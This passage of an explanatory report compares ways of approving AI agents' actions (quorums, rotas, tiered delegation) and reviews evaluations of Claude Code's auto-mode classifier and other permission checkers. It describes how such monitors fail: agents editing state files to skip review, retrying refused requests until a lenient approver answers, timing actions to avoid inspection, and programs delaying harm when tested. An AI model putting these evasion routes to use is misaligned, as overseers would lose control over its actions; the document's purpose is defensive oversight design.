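Hospitals use sequential review when a second nurse recalculates a dose or a second radiologist reads the same mammogram. The second reviewer sometimes sees the first result and sometimes does not.

The evidence Cymek reviews on double-checking medicines comes mainly from interviews. Staff described feeling less responsible when a colleague would also check, skipping the second check when time was short, and deferring to someone senior. A nurse who glances and signs because a consultant already has is rubber-stamping, but the record still shows two signatures. The interviews show how double-checking can fail, but not how often it does or how many wrong doses it prevents.

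Studies of whether a second reader improves cancer detection in mammograms have had mixed results. Some found that adding a second reader led to slightly more detections. Others found no difference, or concluded that the additional false alarms outweighed the additional detections. One comparison found that radiologists detected marginally more cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reading, but also raised slightly more false alarms. Those studies didn't measure effort, so Cymek cautions that nobody can tell whether loafing explains the small gains.

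Another explanation is that some cancers are hard for anyone to see. If two radiologists miss the same cancers, a second reading adds little, however careful they are. Approvers have this problem too. If 86.4% of harmful requests would fool everyone and the other 13.6% would fool nobody, each person would miss 86.4% of them, and so would a group of any size. Anthropic's trial suggests that errors do overlap, because the testers caught fewer of the automated check's misses than they would have if the errors had been independent.

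Two approvers with different knowledge can miss fewer harmful requests than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose half the harmful requests are bad payments and half are bad database changes. The operations manager catches 80% of the payments and none of the database changes, and a database administrator does the opposite. Each misses 60% overall. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 36%, but they miss only 20% because every harmful request reaches someone who understands it. The company could get the same result with half the reviews by sending each request only to the person who knows about it. A quorum is worth the extra reviews when both people have something different to contribute on the same request.

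### Bybit: several approvers and one false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The money was in a multi-signature wallet, which released funds only when at least three authorised people approved. The authorised people gave all the necessary approvals, but they believed they were approving something else.

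Bybit's staff thought they were signing a routine transfer. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that their screens showed an apparently legitimate transaction with the intended destination. The attackers had altered the software behind those screens, which was made by Bybit's wallet supplier, Safe. The altered code affected only Bybit, so Safe's other customers had no reason to raise an alarm.

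Bybit hired two outside firms, Sygnia and Verichains, to investigate. Sygnia's report, quoted by DL News, traced the attack to malicious code from Safe's systems and found no break-in at Bybit. Verichains reached the same conclusion. Bybit (2025) adds that the attacker had obtained a Safe developer's credentials. The firms' findings favored their client, but Safe confirmed them.

This was a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several checks at once. The three signers all relied on the same false information, so their errors weren't independent. If their errors had been independent, and each signer had a 5% chance of missing a bad transaction, the chance of all three missing it would have been one in 8,000. As it was, three more signers looking at the same screen would probably have approved the transaction too.

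The effect is easy to add to the arithmetic. Let β be the share of harmful requests that mislead everyone who sees the shared screen. If all k approvers must agree and their other errors are independent, the share that passes is

β + (1 − β)mᵏ

With β at 2% and m at 5%, one approver passes 6.9% of harmful requests, two pass 2.2% and three pass 2.0%. A second approver helps a lot, but a third adds very little, and no number of approvers can bring the rate below 2%. To get it lower, the company has to reduce β by giving approvers separate sources of information.

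Bybit had such a source, since its signers used hardware devices that could show what they were about to sign, independently of Safe's screen. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that they approved without verifying the full details on the device. A separate channel helps only if people use it and can understand what it shows. An approval system could encourage this by having at least one approver type in the destination account shown on the second device, so that the software can compare it with the call it is about to run.

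Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* rightly concludes that multi-signature wallets aren't secure if an attacker can deceive the signers. This isn't a reason to go back to one approver. A single signer at Bybit would have seen the same false screen, and an attacker could also have succeeded by simply stealing that person's key.

### When a second approval is worth the cost

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, the first approver misses half of the harmful ones, and a second approver would catch half of the ones the first missed. The second review then prevents one harmful action in every 40,000 requests. If each review costs $3 of someone's time, the second review is worth its cost only if a harmful action would cost more than $120,000. If the second approver is no better than the testers in Anthropic's trial, that threshold rises to about $440,000.

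On these figures, a second approval isn't worth its $3 cost for an ordinary $18,400 payment. For a command that could destroy a customer database worth $2 million, a second review saves $50 on average. Changes to bank details can justify a second review at lower values because fraudsters target them. If one such request in 500 is fraudulent, a second review of an $18,400 payment saves $9.20 on average. These estimates leave out the delay and the harmless requests that the second reviewer wrongly refuses, so the company should want savings well above $3.

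The action should also be hard to reverse. If somebody can restore a deleted file in five minutes, a review the next day catches the mistake without holding up the work. The action should be rare too, because two people must read every request. A quorum is a poor choice for protective actions such as disabling a stolen account, because waiting for a second person gives the attacker more time.

For a payment to a new bank account, the company could have the finance manager phone the supplier on a number from the company's signed contract, and have the operations manager confirm that the goods arrived. Neither would see the other's answer until both had finished, and at least one would check the account number on a system that the purchasing software can't change. A fraudster would then have to fool two people who relied on different evidence. If both managers instead approve the payment from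 the same summary written by the agent, they are both relying on the same claim.

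## Rotation: changing who approves

Rotation changes the approver on a schedule, with one person on duty at a time. The operations manager might approve requests this week, the finance manager next week and the head of purchasing the week after. One person's approval is still enough on any given day, so a fraudster who fools that person gets the money. Under a quorum, the fraudster would have to fool a second person.

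Rotation, like a shared inbox, gives more people the power to approve, and any of them could turn dishonest or lose control of their account. It also doesn't shorten the queue, because one person still has to answer every request.

How often a company should rotate approvers depends on its purpose for rotating them. Changing approvers within a day gives people rest. Changing them every week or so spreads the work and covers absences. Changing them every few years stops an approver from growing too close to the people whose requests they judge.

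### Attention over a long watch

The case for changing approvers within a day comes from research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare but important events. In 1943 the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a test to find out. As Shalev describes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, people watched a pointer move around a blank white surface, one step every second, and reported each time it skipped a step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. Some people watched for two hours, while others did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest in between.

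Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies. The half-hour rest restored it completely. A phone call midway through, telling people to try harder, did the same for a while, but warning them in advance to expect more signals in a "danger zone" made no difference. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) count the call as an interruption. They report that feedback on performance also helped but urging people to be attentive did not, so an email asking the operations manager to be more careful will probably do little.

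Researchers still disagree about whether the decline is a loss of ability to tell signals from everything else or a rise in people's cutoff for reporting one. A review from the 1970s, described by Klein and Feltmate, concluded that the cutoff reliably rises and that ability often holds steady. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that ability fell in most of them. More recent work, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) review in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, again suggests that the cutoff changes, and also that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that no single theory accounts for the decline, and that people who are more motivated or interested decline less.

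This dispute matters for rotation because an approver "reports a signal" by refusing a request. If only the cutoff moves, a rested approver refuses more harmful and harmless requests alike, but is no better at telling them apart.

### Shift lengths at airports and hospitals

Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief jump, whereas an approval request stays on the screen until somebody answers it. Checking baggage X-rays is closer to an approver's job. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time, followed by a 10-minute break or a different task. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) believe that the limit came from vigilance research rather than studies of screening.

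Researchers tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for four months. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others kept to 20. The researchers measured how many of the airport's fake threats each screener caught. Under light and average workloads, the catch rate held steady however long the session lasted. Under heavy workloads, screeners sped up as the session went on and missed more.

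Buser and colleagues cite an earlier airport study that measured this effect. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they caught 94% of the fictional threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30, so their miss rate more than doubled. But in a simulation by Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), performance did not fall over an hour, with or without breaks, though people who worked straight through felt more distressed.

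The largest field study found no loss of detection. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 experts who set their own pace and chose their own breaks. The experts found as large a share of the cancers late in a run of 200 women, which took most of them more than two hours, as at the start. They also called back fewer women for further tests, 3.2% at the end of a run compared with 4.7% at the start, and most women called back don't have cancer. After a break, the share they called back rose again, but they didn't find more cancers. This is what one would expect if rest mainly resets the cutoff for calling a woman back.

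A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss did find a small loss over the first 100 cases, with cancer detections falling by 5% and false alarms by 19%. The English experts and the airport screeners, whose longer sessions averaged about 35 minutes, could stop when they felt tired, so neither study shows what happens to people who have to carry on. Even in air traffic control, the evidence on how long to work without a break often looks contradictory, according to the review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*.

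A fixed 20-minute limit for approvers is therefore hard to justify. It would make more sense to let the operations manager hand over when tired and to schedule relief for the busiest hours. Relief helps less if the next approver faces the same rush of requests, so the company should also try to spread the requests out.

### The most that a fresh approver can add

Rotation can at best keep approvers as accurate as they are when fresh. In Anthropic's trial, fresh testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, so replacing each tester before their accuracy declined would still have let about 83% through.

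The limit matters less where fresh approvers do well. If the operations manager catches 80% of bad payments in the morning and 40% by late afternoon, bringing in a replacement at lunchtime could prevent a lot of harm. A company should therefore measure its approver's catch rate at the start of the day before drawing up a rota. A replacement who knows more about the requests could also exceed the first person's best rate, but that gain would come from expertise and wouldn't require a rota.

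Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing a seeded test should trigger a break, a change of approver or retraining. This works only if fresh approvers usually pass. Suppose an approver catches 90% of tests when fresh and 50% when tired. A tired approver is then five times as likely to miss a test, so a miss is a useful warning. At the rates in Anthropic's trial, fresh testers miss 83% and tired ones about 95%, so a miss is almost no evidence of tiredness, and the company would have to change approvers after most tests whether or not they were tired.

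### Borrowing from on-call engineers

Software companies already rotate a similar duty. Google's site reliability engineers keep services such as Search and Gmail running, and when something breaks, an alert goes to whoever is on call. Google's *Dealing with Interrupts* explains that each shift has a single engineer partly to avoid the bystander effect, in which people leave a problem because they assume somebody else will deal with it. A second engineer typically acts as backup.

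Google's *Being On-Call* derives team size from a limit on each person's workload. Engineers may spend at most a quarter of their time on call. With two on duty at once, for a week at a time, a single-site team needs at least eight people. A team split between two sites needs six at each, and if the sites are in suitable time zones, nobody has to work nights. Google's *On-Call* recommends a ninth person at a single site, so that somebody can leave the rota for a while without overloading the others.

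Google also limits how many incidents an engineer handles. Each takes about six hours on average, including finding the cause and fixing it, so the limit is two per 12-hour shift. On a typical day there should be none.

The comparison with the operations manager fails here because ten approval requests an hour add up to 120 in a 12-hour night, which would leave the approver no chance to sleep. Staffing one approver's desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before holidays. A company that wants an on-call approver rather than a night shift has to hold routine payments until morning and wake the approver only for urgent decisions, such as whether to disable a stolen account.

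The time limit also affects how much freedom people have while on call. Google's engineers typically have 5 minutes to respond for the most urgent systems and 30 for others. An engineer with 30 minutes can run a quick errand, but one with 5 has to stay within reach of a laptop. A manager with 10 minutes to approve a request wouldn't have much more freedom than the engineer with 5.

Suppose the company has four people who can judge purchases. Each could be on duty one week in four and serve as backup for another week. That puts them on call half the time, twice Google's limit, which might be tolerable if they are rarely called at night. But it may be that none of the four understands database commands, in which case requests from the software agents would need a separate rota. A small company may not have enough qualified people for both.

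A rota can also have too many people on it. Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter, because people who go longer lose touch with the systems and may not discover what they have forgotten until something breaks. With one approver on duty each week, a rota of 13 people would give each person one turn a quarter, and a rota of 26 would give each person two a year. Google's teams also rehearse by role-playing past incidents. Approvers could do the same with old requests, including frauds that got through. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between work with AI and the same work without it, so approvers could spend part of their off-duty weeks buying steel without AI.

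New approvers need time to learn. Most of Google's reliability teams expect recruits to need three to nine months before they are ready for on-call work. In one new team, the more experienced members shadowed the old team's shifts, then took over with the old team as backup.

When a service causes too many alerts, Google's engineers can, in extreme cases, make its developers take over on-call duty until they improve it. An approver who gets 200 pointless requests a day should have a similar power. But giving the approvals to the agents' owners would be risky, because they want the work to go through. It would be safer to let the approver pause the agents until their owners fix the problem.

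### Changing approvers every few years

The argument for rotating approvers every few years is that familiarity weakens scrutiny. An operations manager who has dealt with the same supplier for a decade may approve its invoices on trust, or may be taking a share of the money. A successor without that relationship may question an arrangement that everyone else has stopped noticing. A dishonest approver also has to worry about what the next one will find, which Gerald Cotten did not while he ran QuadrigaCX alone.

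Over the same years, the manager learns what steel should cost and which suppliers deliver late, and a new person starts without that knowledge. Having somebody else take over for a few weeks each year, with full access to the records, brings much of the benefit without losing what the manager knows.

### What gets lost at handover

Suppose a purchasing agent spends three weeks arranging a steel contract. In the first week, the operations manager approves a deposit on condition that the supplier sends a safety certificate before the company pays the rest. Two weeks later, the agent asks the finance manager, who is now on duty, to approve paying the balance. The amount and the account are correct, but the finance manager doesn't know about the certificate requirement.

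Rotation can also hide a harmful sequence of steps. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, one approver might let the agent copy the raw rows on Friday and another might let it send the file on Monday, so neither would see the whole sequence.

Agents are taking on longer tasks, which are more likely to outlast an approver's shift. Reid and colleagues reproduce measurements by the research organization METR showing that the length of software tasks agents can complete alone has risen rapidly since late 2024. METR measures length by how long a task takes a person, and an agent may finish much sooner. But a purchase that depends on a supplier's replies can outlast a shift however fast the agent works.

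The best-known evidence that better handovers prevent mistakes comes from hospitals. I-PASS is a checklist for doctors who pass their patients to the next shift. It covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of things to do, and what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that after Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programs for doctors in the United States and Canada, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. According to *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs*, the doctors had been making about 24 errors per 100 admissions, so errors fell by five or six per 100.

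The study compared the same programs before and after, so other changes over that period could explain part of the improvement. The programs introduced training and an electronic tool along with the checklist, and nobody can say how much each contributed. A later project in orthopedic surgery had less impressive results. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 handovers and found that most of the information they looked for was still better after 18 months, but found no significant change in readmissions, urinary infections or blood clots.

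Getting people to keep using the checklist is the main difficulty. In a 2016 study cited in *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. Approval software could fill in most of a handover by listing running tasks, pending requests, and every refusal or condition with its reason. The outgoing approver would add anything the software has no record of, such as "the supplier hasn't called back about the new account". The incoming approver would confirm each open condition before taking over.

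Alternatively, the company can leave a long task with the approver who first dealt with it. That preserves the context, but the agent has to wait whenever that person is away.

### Waiting for a lenient approver

Suppose three of the four approvers each let through 20% of harmful requests and the fourth lets through 80%. A harmful request that arrives at a random time has a 35% chance of approval. Someone who knows the rota can raise that to 80% by waiting for the fourth approver's week. Submitting the request to all four in turn requires no knowledge of the rota and gives about a 90% chance, if each approver judges it independently.

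Staff will quickly learn which approvers are lenient. An agent may not need to learn this, because if it retries a refused payment every few days, it will reach a lenient approver sooner or later. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could time its actions accordingly. Agents therefore shouldn't be able to read the rota or the record of who approved what.

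Written criteria reduce the differences between approvers. "Refuse any new account until you have phoned the supplier on the number in the contract" leaves less room for leniency than "check that the payment looks right". The company can also compare refusal rates. If one manager refuses 30 of 1,000 requests and another refuses 10 of 1,000 similar ones, the difference is unlikely to be chance, and the two should review some of the same requests together to find out who is right.

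The software has to record refusals by the action requested rather than the wording of the request. If the operations manager refuses to pay $18,400 to a new account, the software should link a later request for $18,000 to the same account to that refusal. Sending the new request back to the same manager could mean a three-week wait under a four-person rota. The approver on duty can decide instead, but should see the earlier refusal and its reason, and should have to record what has changed since.

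The rota also needs protection. A dishonest approver could swap shifts to be on duty when a particular payment arrives. Google lets engineers change the schedule but recommends that a colleague review each change, and an approval team could do the same.

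## Tiered delegation: sending only some decisions to a person

Tiered delegation changes which requests reach a person, whereas quorums and rotas change who answers them. Fixed rules or software decide some actions, and the rest go to people at increasing levels of authority.

Approvers then get fewer requests, and a larger share of them should be refused. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and people see a tenth of all actions, including 80% of the harmful ones. One request in 125 is now harmful, which should make approvers more willing to refuse. The other 20% of harmful actions never reach a person, so the design depends heavily on how well the rules and the software sort actions.

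### Five tiers

The purchasing company could sort its agents' actions like this:

| Tier | Who or what decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Nobody can approve it | An agent widening its own permissions or deleting backups |
| Allowed by rule | A fixed rule | Reading stock levels, reordering printer paper |
| Automated review | A separate AI model | Payments up to $10,000 to known accounts, deletions that a tested backup can restore |
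| Front-line approval | A purchasing clerk or a database administrator | Larger payments to known accounts, changes to the live system |
| Senior approval | The operations manager and the finance manager together | Payments to new accounts, deletions that nobody can undo |

The $18,400 payment to a new account goes to the two managers. The same payment to the supplier's usual account goes to the clerk.

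The forbidden tier has to block actions, because making them costly for the agent isn't enough. Besanson shows why with a simple case. Suppose an agent scores G when a risky action works and loses M when it breaks a rule, which happens with probability ε. The agent scores better on average by taking the risk whenever

ε < G/(G + M)

If G is 1,000 and M is a million, the agent gains by taking any risk below about one in 1,000. Raising the penalty lowers that threshold but never removes it. The block also has to be enforced outside the agent's instructions, as the deletion of Summer Yue's emails showed.

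Some engineers already sort actions this way. Vorwerck describes a prototype at Nuro that sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. An engineer at the software company Gusto lets an automated reviewer handle most work but checks changes to production systems by hand. An engineer at Garner Health barred automatic approval of any message to another person.

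### Stakes, reversibility and uncertainty

What a review is worth depends on how much a bad action would cost, how much of that cost somebody could undo, and how likely the action is to be bad. A rough estimate of the loss that one review prevents is

p × L × u × c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, u the share of the loss that nobody can undo, and c the reviewer's catch rate. The table assumes a catch rate of 50%.

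| Action | p | L | u | Loss prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $18,400 to the usual account | 1 in 1,000 | $18,400 | 50% | $4.60 |
| Pay $18,400 to a new account | 1 in 500 | $18,400 | 100% | $18.40 |
| Delete a database with a tested backup | 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | 0.1% | $1 |
| Delete a database without a backup | 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | 100% | $1,000 |

If a review costs $3, a person should check every action here except the deletion with a backup. Reviewing a payment to a known account pays for itself above $12,000, so the company's current $5,000 limit is probably too low. The backup makes a thousandfold difference, which suggests making actions reversible can be a better investment than reviewing them.

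These estimates are only as accurate as p, and the company can't know p for a kind of action it has never seen. New kinds of action should therefore start in a higher tier and move down as evidence accumulates. Reid and colleagues would have people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence, and leave low-risk, reversible ones to automated rules. L should also include harm to customers, and the company should treat a loss that could close it with more caution than an average suggests.

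Sorting also shortens the queue. Suppose 18 requests arrive each hour. Rules and the automated reviewer settle 12, the clerk gets five, and the managers get one. If reviews still take 3 minutes on average, requests sent to the clerk wait one minute, compared with 27 minutes when the operations manager received all 18.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The best-documented automated reviewer is auto mode in Claude Code, which Anthropic announced in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it decides:

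1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run at once. So do actions that match the user's own "allow" rules, though auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls.
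4. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, the model considers the action again with step-by-step reasoning.
5. The classifier applies more than 20 default rules against actions such as mass deletion or disabling logs, then checks for exceptions and for what the user asked.
6. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way.

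After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again. If no user is present, the software ends the run. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Companies can add their own bans.

The classifier's input excludes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might lead it to approve a bad action. It also excludes the results of earlier calls, which protects the classifier from malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Without this information, the classifier can't always determine what an action will affect. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier may be unable to determine whose job that is.

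### What Anthropic's tests found

In Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. An early version of the classifier did slightly worse on real mistakes, missing 17% of the 52 cases Anthropic collected in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

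The second look accounts for both figures. The first answer alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid interrupting people's work. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite a shared project's history.

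Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

In real use, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions, against 2.4% with auto mode. It counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level, but this wasn't a randomised trial because users chose their own mode.

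Counting only flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. Suppose each mode produced 12 harmful sessions, but the safety system flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 automatic ones, perhaps because it also flagged harmful attempts that auto mode had blocked. The share of flagged sessions that were harmful would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, despite equal harm. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or of all sessions in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

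Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic had already seen some of those attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, these changes would have lowered it to about 8%, so the improvement seems to extend to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen.

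In another outside test, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents through malicious instructions in the material they read, and none succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks turned off.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

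Auto mode did much worse on requests chosen because they left the limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 software-operations requests in which the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope or the risk isn't. In one type of task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key permits deleting only the user's own.

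Claude Code's agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the system as a whole missed 81% of those that went out of bounds. More than a third of the 253 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When the usual command wasn't available, agents sometimes edited a file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect without any review. Among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the choice of requests and don't consider the two results contradictory.

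*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. The checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 37%, 31% and 10% of permitted actions, respectively. A useful checker blocks out-of-scope actions more often than permitted ones, but none of the three did so by a statistically significant margin.

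This probably happened because nobody had told the checkers the rules. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor the results of the agent's earlier calls. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limit, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Bad actions missed, original request | Bad actions missed, limit stated | Good actions blocked, original request | Good actions blocked, limit stated |
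|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Using a stronger model did not make up for leaving the limit unstated. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 bad actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's checker went from missing 10 of 24 to missing one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a second-stage verdict and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, its wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

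Telling the agents the limit worked even better. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with a sentence stating the limit, none proposed an out-of-scope action. Yang and colleagues took those sentences from the benchmark's answer key, but a company would have to write its own and keep them up to date.

The operations manager wouldn't know whose files the user meant either. It would help both a designated approver and software if, before an agent starts, its owner wrote down what it may access or change.

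### Rules that people write for themselves

Stating limits in advance helps only if people are willing to commit to them. Yan studied this with 113 Americans who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

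One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent them the other ten to decide, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

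| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules cut the number of prompts but gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules took less time than approving every action, though this difference could also be due to chance.

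The main reason is that people mostly avoided deciding in advance. Of the 140 rules they wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically. Every private-data action in the scenario was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate action. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category.

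It is less clear why people who had written rules approved so much more when asked. People who chose "never" for a category didn't see those requests, so the remaining prompts may have gone to more lenient people. But the overall blocking rate was still the lowest, even though it counts the actions that "never" stopped. Perhaps people felt that their rules already protected them. Yan's study can't distinguish between these explanations.

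The result is a reason not to rely on Turan's argument that fewer requests lead to better review. It doesn't refute that argument as it applies to a busy approver, because eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. The study also had no real money or data at stake, and its categories were broad. Yan assigned some later participants only to the standing-rules group, but the original random sample gave a slightly larger difference of 25.0 points.

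The purchasing company could settle part of the decision about new suppliers in advance by refusing any without a signed contract, whereas a rule to ask the clerk only postpones it. Yan suggests that software could also learn from repeated answers, for instance by proposing an "allow" rule for one recipient after several approvals. That would reduce prompts, but it would also turn a careless approver's habits into permanent rules.

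### Running an action before judging it

A reviewer who reads only a command may not know what it will do. For example, a command to clear out old build files can delete the source code if somebody has changed the script it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewer called Caper that tries a command before judging it.

Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the agent's command in it with the network switched off. It records which files the command changed, which sensitive files it read and where it tried to send data. A language model compares a short version of this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the software keeps the changes. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

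The researchers tested Caper on 682 tasks in which carrying out a request carelessly could cause harm, and on 102 tasks that hid a destructive step inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. Each hidden-harm task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. To make a fair comparison, they also put Caper inside Claude Code in place of auto mode's classifier:

| Reviewer inside Claude Code | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
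|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

In the researchers' own agent software, Caper did slightly better on the first set (6.7%) and slightly worse on the second (7.8%). Both reviewers ran on an OpenAI model, so these aren't the results Anthropic's classifier model would give. The comparison is still good evidence that seeing an action's effects helps a reviewer.

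Predicting a command's effects doesn't work as well as observing them. When a model predicted what each command would do, harm in the hidden-harm tasks fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, compared with 1.0% when it had the observed effects. The typical decision with the record of observed effects took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it.

Caper can't undo anything that leaves the workspace. The purchasing company could use it to undo a software agent's database change but not the $18,400 payment, because restoring a snapshot doesn't reverse a bank transfer. A harmful program could also detect that it is in a test environment and delay its harmful actions. Wu and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper.

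### Should one AI model judge another?

Besanson advises against asking a second language model whether an action is acceptable. The extra call slows the agent down, and the second model can be as unpredictable as the first. Besanson prefers exact tests of amounts, identities and data sources, such as the rule that sends large purchase orders to a person. If a decision does require understanding language, developers should turn that judgment into a fixed rule or a predictable classifier.

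Anthropic uses a second model because exact rules can't determine what a user wanted. For example, whether an agent is right to delete a branch of a project depends on whether the user asked for it or the agent only assumed it would help.

The objection about speed seems weak for this use, since a few seconds hardly matter to a payment that might otherwise wait half an hour for a manager. The objection about unpredictability is stronger. Yang and colleagues report that Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions in three rounds and missed 13, then 10, then 16. An exact test of who owned each file would have given the same answer every time.

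But somebody has to write that test, and in AmPermBench nobody had. Besanson's own simulation had no violations of its strictest rules because those rules were exactly right, so it is weak evidence about a company whose rules are incomplete. Which side is right therefore depends on whether the company can express a limit as a test of recorded facts. It can test whether an account is on the supplier's record, but not whether an order makes sense given what the factory is planning.

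Most companies will have both kinds of limit and can use both kinds of check. Exact rules should come first, as they mostly do in Claude Code, and a model can review what they don't settle. The model should never be able to approve an action that a rule has refused. Letting a model weigh authorisation against risk is dangerous. In one Codex run with the limits stated, the checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because they seemed small or reversible.

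Reid and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge can make the same errors as the system it evaluates, or be too agreeable towards it. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewing model, as auto mode does, removes one source of influence but doesn't help if both models misread the request in the same way. Using a reviewing model from a different developer might reduce these shared errors. Yang and colleagues tried nine models in ten settings, and the best at telling good actions from bad missed 29% of the bad ones and blocked 30% of the good ones. They didn't report how often different models missed the same actions.

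### Actions that end up in the wrong tier

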